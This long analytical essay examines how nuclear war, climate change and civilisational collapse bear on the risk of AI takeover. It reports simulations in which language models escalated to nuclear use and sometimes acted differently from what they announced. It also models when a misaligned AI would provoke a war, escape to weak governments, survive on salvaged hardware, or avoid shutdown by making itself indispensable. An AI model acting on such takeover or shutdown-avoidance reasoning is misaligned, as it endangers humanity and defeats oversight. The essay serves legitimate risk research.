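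Once AI is self-sufficient, people lose the protection that came from being needed. Suppose a catastrophe destroys 90 percent of the machines and kills 90 percent of humanity. If the remaining machines doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for the early years of a robot economy, they would recover in a little over three years. A human population growing by 2 percent a year would need about 116 years. The machines would probably recover more slowly, because the estimate assumes working mines and supply chains, but they could be much slower and still recover long before people did.

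Such a difference would be dangerous if human power had been the main restraint on a misaligned AI, but much less dangerous if the AI did not seek control. An aligned AI could use its industry to feed the survivors and rebuild their cities. Once AI is self-sufficient, the effect of a catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how well people had solved alignment beforehand.

Some catastrophes would do more damage to machines than to people. A severe geomagnetic storm could destroy much of a power grid without killing many people directly. If AI had already taken over, such a storm might give people a chance to regain control, provided they could still feed themselves without the machines.

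## Nuclear war and the risk of AI takeover

AI could make nuclear war more likely, and a nuclear war could change the chance that AI later takes control. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support or undermine the other. For example, a race to build AI might provoke a war that sets AI development back by decades.

### How AI could make war more likely

A state that starts a nuclear war can expect its enemy to retaliate. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that this deterrent could break down during an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates research and technology advances far faster than it does today. If one country got far enough ahead, its rivals might lose the ability to strike back. They could see this coming and attack while they still had the chance. This is Fearon's commitment problem between states, and it could arise before any new weapons existed,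 because the rivals would only need to expect them.

Faster progress would also give states more to hide. A country with a powerful new weapon may be unable to demonstrate it without letting its enemies learn from it and respond. Those enemies might then start a war they would have avoided if they had known about the weapon. They might also attack because they fear a lead that doesn't exist.

Leaders could blunder into war even when peace was in everyone's interest. They would have to judge technologies that were new last month and guess which ones would arrive next year, under great stress and with no precedent to learn from. National pride could lead them to reject deals that would leave everybody better off. Moral revulsion might hold them back, but Cotton-Barratt thinks we can't count on it.

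These are reasons to expect more danger, but they don't show how much more. Retaliation may be hard to prevent because some nuclear weapons are on submarines. If a country had ten submarines at sea and AI gave an attacker an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would have only a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. Few leaders would start a war on those odds. But the country with the submarines might not know how good the attacker's technology was, and could strike first out of fear.

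Cotton-Barratt also considers what someone might guess without knowing these details, which is that AI is as likely to cut the risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. That guess makes the average risk about five times higher. If the risk is now 0.05 percent a year, it would become either 0.005 or 0.5 percent, which average about 0.25 percent. War would also be more likely just before or during the arrival of advanced AI than if the annual risk were constant.

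Cotton-Barratt mainly proposes that states agree early on how to share the power that AI brings, not only the wealth, since some leaders want power for its own sake. He also wants to give decision-makers better analysis. One reader doubted that analysis would help, because attempts to change people's minds had achieved little during the pandemic. Cotton-Barratt replied that only a few leaders would need convincing. AI tools might help people make wiser decisions, but he expects the danger to grow before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to reduce it.

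### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could use their fear of one another's AI to keep the peace, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its makers kept control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Before that happened, the superpower would threaten to disable the rival's project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical damage.

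If the threats worked, nobody would build superintelligence and the risk of takeover would fall. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that MAIM is the opposite of a race, since each side slows itself as well as its rival. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *Time* in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His plan begins with a treaty that defines what is prohibited, whereas MAIM could begin with threats alone.

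A missile launch is hard to miss, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Suppose that 5 of 100 large AI projects are dangerously advanced, and that spies flag 90 percent of those five but also 10 percent of the other 95. On average, they would flag 14 projects, 9.5 of them harmless. If states attacked every flagged project, about two thirds of their attacks would be mistakes.

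A correct warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, identifies two assumptions behind the proposal: that states can monitor some level of progress before superintelligence, and that interrupting a project at that level would prevent superintelligence. The second assumption is weaker if a developer can finish the work with a small amount of hidden hardware.

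Sabotage could also escalate. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone) and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Developers would have good reasons to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs anyway. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if this protection worked, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

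MAIM therefore reduces the risk of AI takeover by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. That trade-off might be good if states could stop a dangerous project by corrupting its data, but terrible if they had to bomb a nuclear power's territory. Better inspection would help in either case, because states would have less need to guess about one another's projects.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

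AI could also influence a crisis by giving advice. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) argues that autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill a million people in the near future, partly because of their cost, and that the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons is a greater concern. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons, but AI could still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

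*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment to find out what language models would recommend in a 14-day crisis. Five models acted for nations and chose from 27 possible actions. All of them escalated, and their choices followed no predictable pattern.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield,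 in 95 percent of games.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

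The rules help explain this refusal to concede. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that showed restraint therefore tended to lose territory unless its opponent also showed restraint. Real leaders sometimes gain from a concession, as when each side in the Cuban missile crisis gave up some of its missiles.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in a scenario with no threat of retaliation. The models advised a nuclear-armed country that was competing with a defenceless one for a resource. A nuclear attack guaranteed victory, and the instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win. Five models launched in most runs even when their side was already far ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the English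 instructions also told it to write out all its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When they told it to write out its reasoning in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, found much less alarming results. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats of nuclear force were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

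The answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Payne's 95 percent and the 2 percent in the benchmark are not as far apart as they look, because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

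$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 47\ \text{percent}$$

Repetition could therefore explain about half of Payne's figure. The rest probably comes from the rules, the opponents and the fact that one attack makes another more likely.

These simulations show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another, since a deadline or a change of language can remove it. A model that gives different answers to the same question would be an especially dangerous adviser if leaders had time to ask only once. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that no method yet exists for verifying that a model would not escalate catastrophically in military use. The simulations don't estimate how likely AI is to cause a war, because the models' choices had no real consequences and nobody knows whether a president would follow a model's advice. Jensen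 and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

### What a large war would do to the machines

RAND's researchers concluded that a nuclear war would not kill everyone, but it could still wreck the industry behind AI, which depends on a few very vulnerable suppliers. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory for AI processors. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could all be close to the fighting in a war between great powers.

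A chip plant could stop working in a nuclear war even if no weapon hit it. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, and the company needed more than a month to restore normal production. That outage was brief and happened in a rich country at peace. After a nuclear war, the plant's suppliers might be gone as well.

The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can also damage electrical equipment far away. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can disrupt or destroy electronics. Like a geomagnetic storm, a later part drives currents through long power lines for up to several minutes, which can overheat large transformers. In 1962, an American test high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

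Nobody has tested such an explosion on a modern power grid, so experts rely on models and laboratory tests, and they disagree. A US congressional commission warned in 2008 that parts of the country could lose power for months or longer. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, concluded that a single explosion could black out several states but would probably damage few large transformers. A large war would be worse than the institute's scenario, because it could involve several such explosions and direct attacks on power stations.

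Data centres would probably lose electricity before they lost their chips. Their backup generators typically have fuel for only a few days. Data centres in countries that were not attacked might keep running, and copies of AI models could survive on any undamaged disk.

Destroying chips would delay AI less than one might expect, as long as people could make more. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a war destroys 90 percent of it. The world would then have as many chips as it had 3.3 years earlier. If the war also destroys the chip plants, the remaining chips will slowly wear out, but most will be fairly new because the stock was growing so fast. If each chip lasts six years, 89 percent of the remaining chips will still work after three years, about half after five, and none after six. People who survived and had enough electricity would therefore have several years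 to use these chips or restart a plant.

### Would a war buy time?

Cotton-Barratt gives little weight to the idea that, if advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, a war could help by delaying it. He argues that most people and most technological progress would survive a nuclear war, although it would set the world economy back a long way. The surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile. They would have stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI, and would put less effort into being careful or considering a pause.

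Most of the knowledge needed to build AI would probably survive a nuclear war, since research papers and programs exist in thousands of copies. The skills of chip workers would be easier to lose. Lee guesses that restarting chip plants without those workers could take decades. If so, a war could delay AI for much longer than the loss of hardware alone would. Survivors also couldn't race to build AI without a working industry.

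The risk of AI takeover could rise most after a medium-sized war, which would increase hostility without removing the means to build AI. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip plants but left most American and Chinese cities standing might delay AI by only a few years, and both governments would still have working laboratories and would see each other as bitter enemies. An all-out exchange would delay AI for longer, but might leave nobody able to compete for a generation.

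One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay thought survivors might instead fear dangerous technology and try hard to avoid another disaster. Cotton-Barratt replied that this was plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less so after a nuclear war. He thought survivors were somewhat more likely to create a world government to prevent a repeat. Such a government could restrict AI everywhere, which would lower the risk considerably.

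It is unclear whether a nuclear war before anyone has built advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. A war would more certainly delay advanced AI, but as the example with illustrative probabilities showed, a delay makes people safer in the long run only if they use the time well. Frightened governments with damaged universities would probably not use it well.

### A war fought with AI that still needs people

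A nuclear war might come when armed forces already rely on advanced AI but AI still depends on human workers. In 2023, Maas and colleagues described military uses of AI such as logistics, intelligence analysis and cyber defence, and expected technical and organisational obstacles to slow its adoption. A war would remove some of those obstacles. Commanders who had lost staff or communications would have to let software make more decisions, and a country that waited for human approval might lose to one that didn't.

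War would also weaken the checks on AI. Governments would keep more of their systems secret, and few officials would delay deploying a weapon during a war to test whether it behaved differently when unobserved. Armed forces would want data centres with their own electricity, strong protection against hackers and enough backups to survive an attack. These features would make a misaligned system harder to switch off.

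Governments may be slow to reverse wartime measures when the fighting ends. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952, almost seven years after the Second World War ended. A ruined country would find it much harder to give up an AI that ran its railways and food distribution.

But a war at this stage would also damage the industry that keeps AI running, so it could help AI take control while making that control harder to keep. The risk would probably rise most in countries that escaped serious damage, because they could delegate heavily to military AI and still have the industry to run it.

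### A war that a misaligned AI might provoke

Cotton-Barratt deliberately leaves out wars that a misaligned AI starts. An AI that wanted power might see an advantage in a war that weakened governments, but such a war would also destroy the infrastructure it runs on.

Let $p$ be the AI's chance of gaining control if there is no war, and $w$ its chance after a war. Let $s$ be the chance that enough industry survives the war to keep it running. If the AI cares only about gaining lasting control, it prefers war when

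$$w \times s > p$$

As long as AI depends on people and on a few chip plants, a patient AI with long-term goals would have good reason to prevent a nuclear war. Suppose that a war would raise its chance of gaining control from 20 to 50 percent, but that enough industry to sustain it would have only a 30 percent chance of surviving. Its chance of lasting control would then be 15 percent with a war, compared with 20 percent without one.

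Two changes could reverse this. First, if the AI expected people to shut it down soon, its chance of lasting control without a war might be only 1 percent, and the 15 percent chance with a war would look attractive. Second, if machines could repair their own power stations and chip plants in many parts of the world, $s$ might rise to 80 percent, and a war would give the AI a 40 percent chance of lasting control. It would still lose a lot of equipment, but its human opponents might lose more. The most dangerous time would be when AI could survive without people but did not yet control them. An AI that was already in control would have little to gain from a nuclear war.

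Even then, a crisis might be more useful to the AI than a war. Frightened governments would give it more authority, and its data centres would remain intact. But crises are hard to control. Accidents happened in 86 percent of Payne's games, and the other side could not tell they were accidents. An AI that tried to keep people afraid could therefore start a war unintentionally.

An AI could also help cause a war without planning to take over. A system whose only goal was to win the current confrontation would not be deterred by the prospect of losing future chip supplies. The simulations are more relevant to this danger than to a deliberate bid for power, since some of the models chose nuclear attack because it was the best way to win. Promises to keep humans in charge of the launch decision would give only limited protection, because those humans might rely on the same system to detect an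 attack.

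## Environmental and societal collapse

Climate change does its damage over decades, whereas a nuclear war would harm people and machines within days. Climate change may never cause a collapse by itself, but it could weaken governments and create conflict between countries while they are deciding how to handle AI.

### Climate change, conflict and weak governments

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They cite a projection of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming by 2100, and treat 3°C or more as extreme. Their concerns include food shortages and heat. At 2°C of warming, the world's main maize regions have a 7 percent chance each year of losing more than a tenth of their harvest, and at 4°C the chance rises to 86 percent. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. With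 fairly high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion would by 2070.

Many of the places that will become this hot already have unstable governments. Kemp and colleagues are more cautious about conflict, which they say has a complicated relationship with climate. They think climate change may be a risk factor, especially where ethnic groups are already fighting. They also ask whether great powers might fight "warm wars" over shrinking carbon budgets, climate damage or experiments with reflecting sunlight.

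Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the worst cases. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study them, but argue that they already get much attention in research and public debate. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that these risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4°C in its Sixth Assessment Report. *Extinction of the human species* takes the narrower range as a sign that catastrophic outcomes are less likely. Kemp and colleagues cite the same range but stress the remaining 18 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. Thawing permafrost and other feedbacks could still produce surprises.

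*Climate Endgame* does not connect climate change with AI takeover. The most plausible link is rivalry between great powers, because the United States and China build most of the leading AI systems. On Ord's figures, great-power war contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points of existential risk. If climate change accounted for a tenth of the danger of such a war, stopping climate change would remove about 0.17 points by this route, and only part of that reduction would involve AI.

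Fragile states have few chip plants or large data centres, so they matter less directly. But Karnofsky thought that AI systems trying to escape human control might look for a government that wanted their services. A government that could no longer pay its officials or keep its water running might accept help from a system that richer countries had tried to shut down. The system would still need computers to run on, and a country with frequent blackouts would struggle to power them.

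The timing also weakens the case for a large effect. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade. If advanced AI arrives in the 2030s, it will come before most of the damage in these projections, in a climate much like today's. If it takes another 50 years, harvest failures and migration could be shaping politics by then.

Causation could also run from AI to climate change. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that an AI "cold war" could divert resources from other dangers, presumably including climate change. Countries that distrust each other are also likely to handle both AI and climate change badly. AI takeover might therefore be more likely in futures with severe warming, even if the warming does not cause it.

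### Machines in a damaged environment

Machines are also vulnerable to environmental deterioration. Chip plants use large amounts of very pure water, and chip makers trucked in water during Taiwan's severe drought in 2021. In July 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at London data centres used by Google and Oracle. Heat can also force power stations to reduce output just as demand for cooling peaks. A breakdown in trade would be worse than any of these, because no country makes everything needed to produce an AI chip.

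Rich companies can adapt to most slow environmental damage. They can move data centres north, build their own power stations and pay more for water than farmers can. Chips also tolerate far more heat than wheat does. Such damage therefore seems likely to hurt people more than machines, as long as it doesn't break up world trade.

A shortage could still turn people against AI. If a city had to choose between cooling its homes and cooling a data centre, its residents would probably want to switch off the data centre, though they might hesitate if it also managed the power grid.

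There is little evidence on these questions. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change. Only 189 of those papers discussed the more extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict in any detail. Nobody seems to have measured how climate stress affects the oversight of AI. Climate change could plausibly make an AI takeover slightly more likely, but there is no good reason yet to think it would be a major cause.

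### Could AI live off the ruins?

A sudden collapse would be much harder for AI to survive, because electricity and supply chains could fail within days. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a critic debated online whether AI could outlast industrial society.

Byrnes imagined that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can start another copy of itself. The robots can also repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Byrnes expects solar panels to work for 30 years, and chips to last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He thinks the robots could find usable chips in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres. The robots could be fairly crude, since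 students have built fingerless ones for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

This AI would eventually have to make new chips, but Byrnes thinks it could take its time and use a much simpler process than today's industry does. For example, it could run millions of slow electron-beam machines in warehouses covering square kilometres.

The critic replied that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The power grid would collapse within days, and the AI would lose all electricity within two weeks. If AI had not automated the economy beforehand, the critic thought it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because easily reached resources would be scarce and it would have little computing power.

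Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need the grid. Many household panels shut down when the grid does, but a good engineer could rewire them using car batteries and other common parts. The critic had missed the assumption about solar panels and, once Byrnes clarified it, agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully. For much of the argument, they had therefore been discussing different situations. Four assumptions still make a large difference.

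**Power.** A large AI chip draws about 700 watts. A 400-watt household solar panel averages perhaps 60 watts, allowing for night and bad weather, so each chip would need batteries and about a dozen panels, roughly one house's worth. The world has around 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels, which could run about 400 million such chips at the same average output. There is enough equipment, but the robots would have to collect and rewire it.

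Byrnes assumes that an AI as capable as a person could run on about one chip. The critic expects the first transformative AI to need far more. If it needed 10,000 chips working closely together, a few houses with solar panels could not run it, and the AI would have to restart a data centre before its batteries ran out.

An AI that relies on salvaged equipment has to restart chip production before too many of its chips fail. Suppose it starts with 100 million chips, and the number still working halves at regular intervals.

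| Time for half of the chips to fail | Left after 30 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.6 million | About 95 | None |
| 10 years | 12.5 million | 98,000 | None |
| 30 years | 50 million | 9.9 million | 98,000 |

If rebuilding takes 30 years, the AI survives in every row. If it takes 300 years, the AI survives only if its chips last as long as Byrnes hopes, and if it takes 3,000 years, the AI runs out of chips in every row. An AI could improve its chances by leaving some chips switched off in dry storage. The 98,000 chips in the bottom row would support 98,000 minds if each needed one chip, as Byrnes assumes, but only nine if each needed 10,000.

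Byrnes assumed that nobody survived, to keep the example simple. In a real collapse, millions of people would be searching houses for the same solar panels and batteries as the AI's two clumsy robots, and they could easily overpower the robots. They might also work for the AI in return for its knowledge of medicine and engineering.

Byrnes is right that no law of nature requires all the hardware to fail within months, but the critic's point holds for current AI, which runs in large data centres that depend on the grid and on human technicians. The critic thinks the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people no longer matter. That takes time, which people can use. Guarding the main data centres also becomes more valuable, because copies that escaped to ordinary computers could do little.

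### Would people recover?

People have a better record than machines of surviving without industry. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human...* defines collapse as the failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems: industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government. She considers three catastrophes that might cause it.

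| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors could live on stored food and other supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish. Many would lack the necessary skills. In the nineteenth century, the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, although local Inuit lived there successfully. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez thinks it very likely that more than 50 million of them could feed themselves without any modern systems. She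 thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Her argument relies on survivors living in many separate groups. If 8 million people lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought in one valley does not cause a flood in another, so the assumption is reasonable for natural dangers. It would fail if a hostile AI had survived the collapse and was looking for people, because the same opponent would threaten every group.

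Surviving a collapse is much easier than rebuilding after it. In a rough draft posted in 2022, Rodriguez considered the pessimistic case in which people lose both industry and farming. Farming began independently in several regions once the climate became stable, so she expects it to return. It is harder to judge whether industry would return, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Rome and Song dynasty China may have come close to industrializing, or they may have lacked something rare that Britain later had.

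The survivors' descendants would have advantages that early humans lacked: engines to take apart, metal that needed no mining and books that explained how things worked. Rodriguez guesses that regaining present technology would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one. Something else might wipe them out during that time. She puts the natural extinction rate at one in 870,000 per year, so the risk of extinction would be about 0.01 percent over a 100-year recovery and nearly 4 percent over a 33,000-year one. She estimates the chance of recovery at between 97 and 99.99 percent.

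The estimate by Byrnes's critic seems long compared with these figures. An AI with all of humanity's technical knowledge should need less time than people who had forgotten nearly everything, unless it had very few chips or robots.

The estimate of 97 to 99.99 percent is probably too optimistic, since it counts only natural dangers and leaves out later wars and engineered diseases. Rodriguez warns that parts of her draft are likely to be substantially wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until conditions change. A hotter climate that a rich society could manage might be disastrous for people trying to restart farming by hand.

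Other researchers have looked at the same question. Rodriguez drew on the work of Haydn Belfield, who contributed the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" to Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*. MacAskill has also written that recovery could take centuries. If recovery is anything like as likely as Rodriguez thinks, a collapse would usually postpone advanced AI without preventing it. Suppose that a civilisation at the present level has a 10 percent chance of collapsing before it builds advanced AI, that it recovers from each collapse with probability 0.97, and that it then faces the same odds again. The chance that it eventually builds advanced AI is

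$$\frac{0.9}{1 - 0.1 \times 0.97} \approx 0.997$$

Even if the chance of recovery were only 50 percent, the answer would be about 95 percent.

### Would democracy and good values return?

*Odds of recovering values after collapse* separates the chance that people regain their technology from the chance that, if they do, they also regain good political systems and values. For example, a society could recover its technology but be a dictatorship.

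In an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and that the world is now more democratic than we should expect if history were rerun. He also expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas. In line with this view, Kemp and colleagues mention a finding that societies exposed to natural disasters and ecological stress tend to have stricter rules and harsher punishments.

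In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) thinks this is too confident. After a nuclear winter, the least damaged places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. People there might remember democracy well enough to want it back even if recovery took a century or two. Ruthless people might survive the first months by looting, but cooperative communities would probably do better over several years. The literature review *Democratic Resilience* offers some support, reporting that more participatory societies tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions.

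OscarD also had an AI model list 74 major civilisations and found about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and the Tlaxcalans. This is weak evidence, as OscarD says. If each of 36 isolated societies had a 4 in 74 chance of inventing democracy, the chance that at least one did would be about 86 percent. But it would matter much more whether the first society to industrialise was democratic. OscarD thinks it might well be, because there is evidence that inclusive institutions help economies grow.

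Denkenberger, replying to OscarD, pointed out that even a temporary decline in values could have permanent effects. If people built advanced AI while their values were worse, they might pass those values on to it, and the AI could then preserve them. This might happen if a harsh society that would have softened over 200 years built AI after 50, but not if it built AI after it had softened.

An AI that faithfully served a cruel government would not have taken over, however terrible the result. The risk of takeover depends less on democracy than on whether governments cooperate and are willing to wait. A strict society might even enforce limits on AI better than a free one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* describes a future with an AI race as significantly worse than one with slow, cautious development, but also allows that a fairly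 humane culture might emerge again as civilisation matures.

### Meeting AI a second time

A rebuilt civilisation would probably know that AI was possible and roughly how to build it. Trained models would be hard to preserve, because disks and tapes usually last for decades at most and somebody would have to keep copying them, but printed books could last for centuries. ChatGPT came 77 years after ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and much of the work in between went into methods that did not lead to it. People with a textbook from 2026 could skip those methods, but they would then have less time to learn from weak systems.

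The shortage of easily reached coal and oil could slow survivors of a collapse as they rebuild, and *Fruit picking as an existential risk* considers the danger that each further collapse would use up more of what remains. Technology reclaimed from the ruins would help, but one reader of that post agreed that other problems seem to outweigh this advantage. A society that ran on wood, rivers and a few solar panels might have computers for many decades before it had enough electricity to train a large AI model. That would give it time to build institutions and study small systems.

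Rivalry might also be weaker after a collapse. If one region industrialised a century before the rest, it would have no close competitors and could develop AI slowly. But if several regions recovered together and blamed one another for the collapse, they might compete harder than countries do now.

Whether people would remember the right lesson depends on what caused the collapse and how long ago it was. MacAskill accepts that a smaller disaster could be a warning, but notes that confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen since Covid-19. If an AI had caused the collapse, survivors would have a strong reason to ban such systems and could pass the ban on to their children. After 500 years, the ban might survive as a religious taboo, which could be effective, or as a legend that engineers didn't take seriously. Rodriguez expects much more to be lost once everyone who saw the old world working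 has died.

These considerations do not clearly show whether a collapse would make displacement by AI more or less likely. The safest case is a fairly quick recovery, led by a region without close rivals, from a disaster that people blame on AI. If recovery from a war between states were slow, instructions for building AI would survive in books, but most of what people had learned about controlling it would be lost. People's values would matter most in the final decades before advanced AI, and nobody can predict those values from the first years after a collapse.

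### When switching off the AI would cause the collapse

An attempt to prevent a takeover could also cause a collapse. If AI ran most of the systems on Rodriguez's list, from farming to government, and people learned it was misaligned, switching it off might cause civilisational collapse as she defines it.

Kemp and colleagues describe a similar problem with solar geoengineering. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could hide the effect of greenhouse gases, but if the spraying stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would arrive very quickly. They think the particles might improve the typical outcome but make the worst one worse. Similarly, AI that runs a country's infrastructure might prevent many ordinary failures but make an enormous one possible. Climate stress could encourage this reliance, because people would find it very hard to refuse an AI that kept power and water flowing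 through a heatwave.

A mild version has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most organisations recovered within days, because their staff knew how to repair the machines and could do some of the work by hand. No society yet depends on AI so heavily that a shutdown would cause a collapse, so nobody knows how bad such a collapse would be.

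The decision could be difficult. Suppose that a shutdown would kill a tenth of humanity, and that a takeover would kill half, as Greenblatt expects on average. Someone who cared only about minimizing deaths would switch the AI off if the chance of a takeover was above 20 percent.

Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term future would use a different threshold. Using the bottom of Rodriguez's range, a collapse would be permanent 3 percent of the time. If that were all, a 3 percent chance of takeover would justify a shutdown. But the survivors would probably build AI again. If the second attempt had a 10 percent chance of ending in a takeover, the total risk after a shutdown would be

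$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.10 = 0.127$$

and a shutdown would be worthwhile only if the chance of takeover without it was above 12.7 percent. This threshold falls if people use the intervening years to make AI safer, and rises if the rebuilt civilisation is more reckless.

A misaligned AI could benefit from this without threatening anybody if it were useful enough that officials kept postponing the decision.

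Whether a shutdown causes a collapse depends largely on how long people can live on stored food, fuel and water, and how long they need to restore essential services without the AI. Many people could die if a city has supplies for two weeks but needs three months to restore deliveries. If the supplies last well beyond the time needed to restore basic deliveries, the shutdown is an expensive emergency. Governments can prepare by storing more and keeping older systems in working order. They could also measure how long restoration takes by switching off the AI in one district at a time, while neighbouring districts can still send help.

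## Probability estimates and the objection that they cannot be tested

The decision to switch off a dangerous AI depends on how likely a takeover would otherwise be. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1 percent to 99.99 percent, partly because people disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### What the surveys asked

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a four-month tournament for 169 people. About half were experts on global dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They debated the chance of human extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but few changed their minds.

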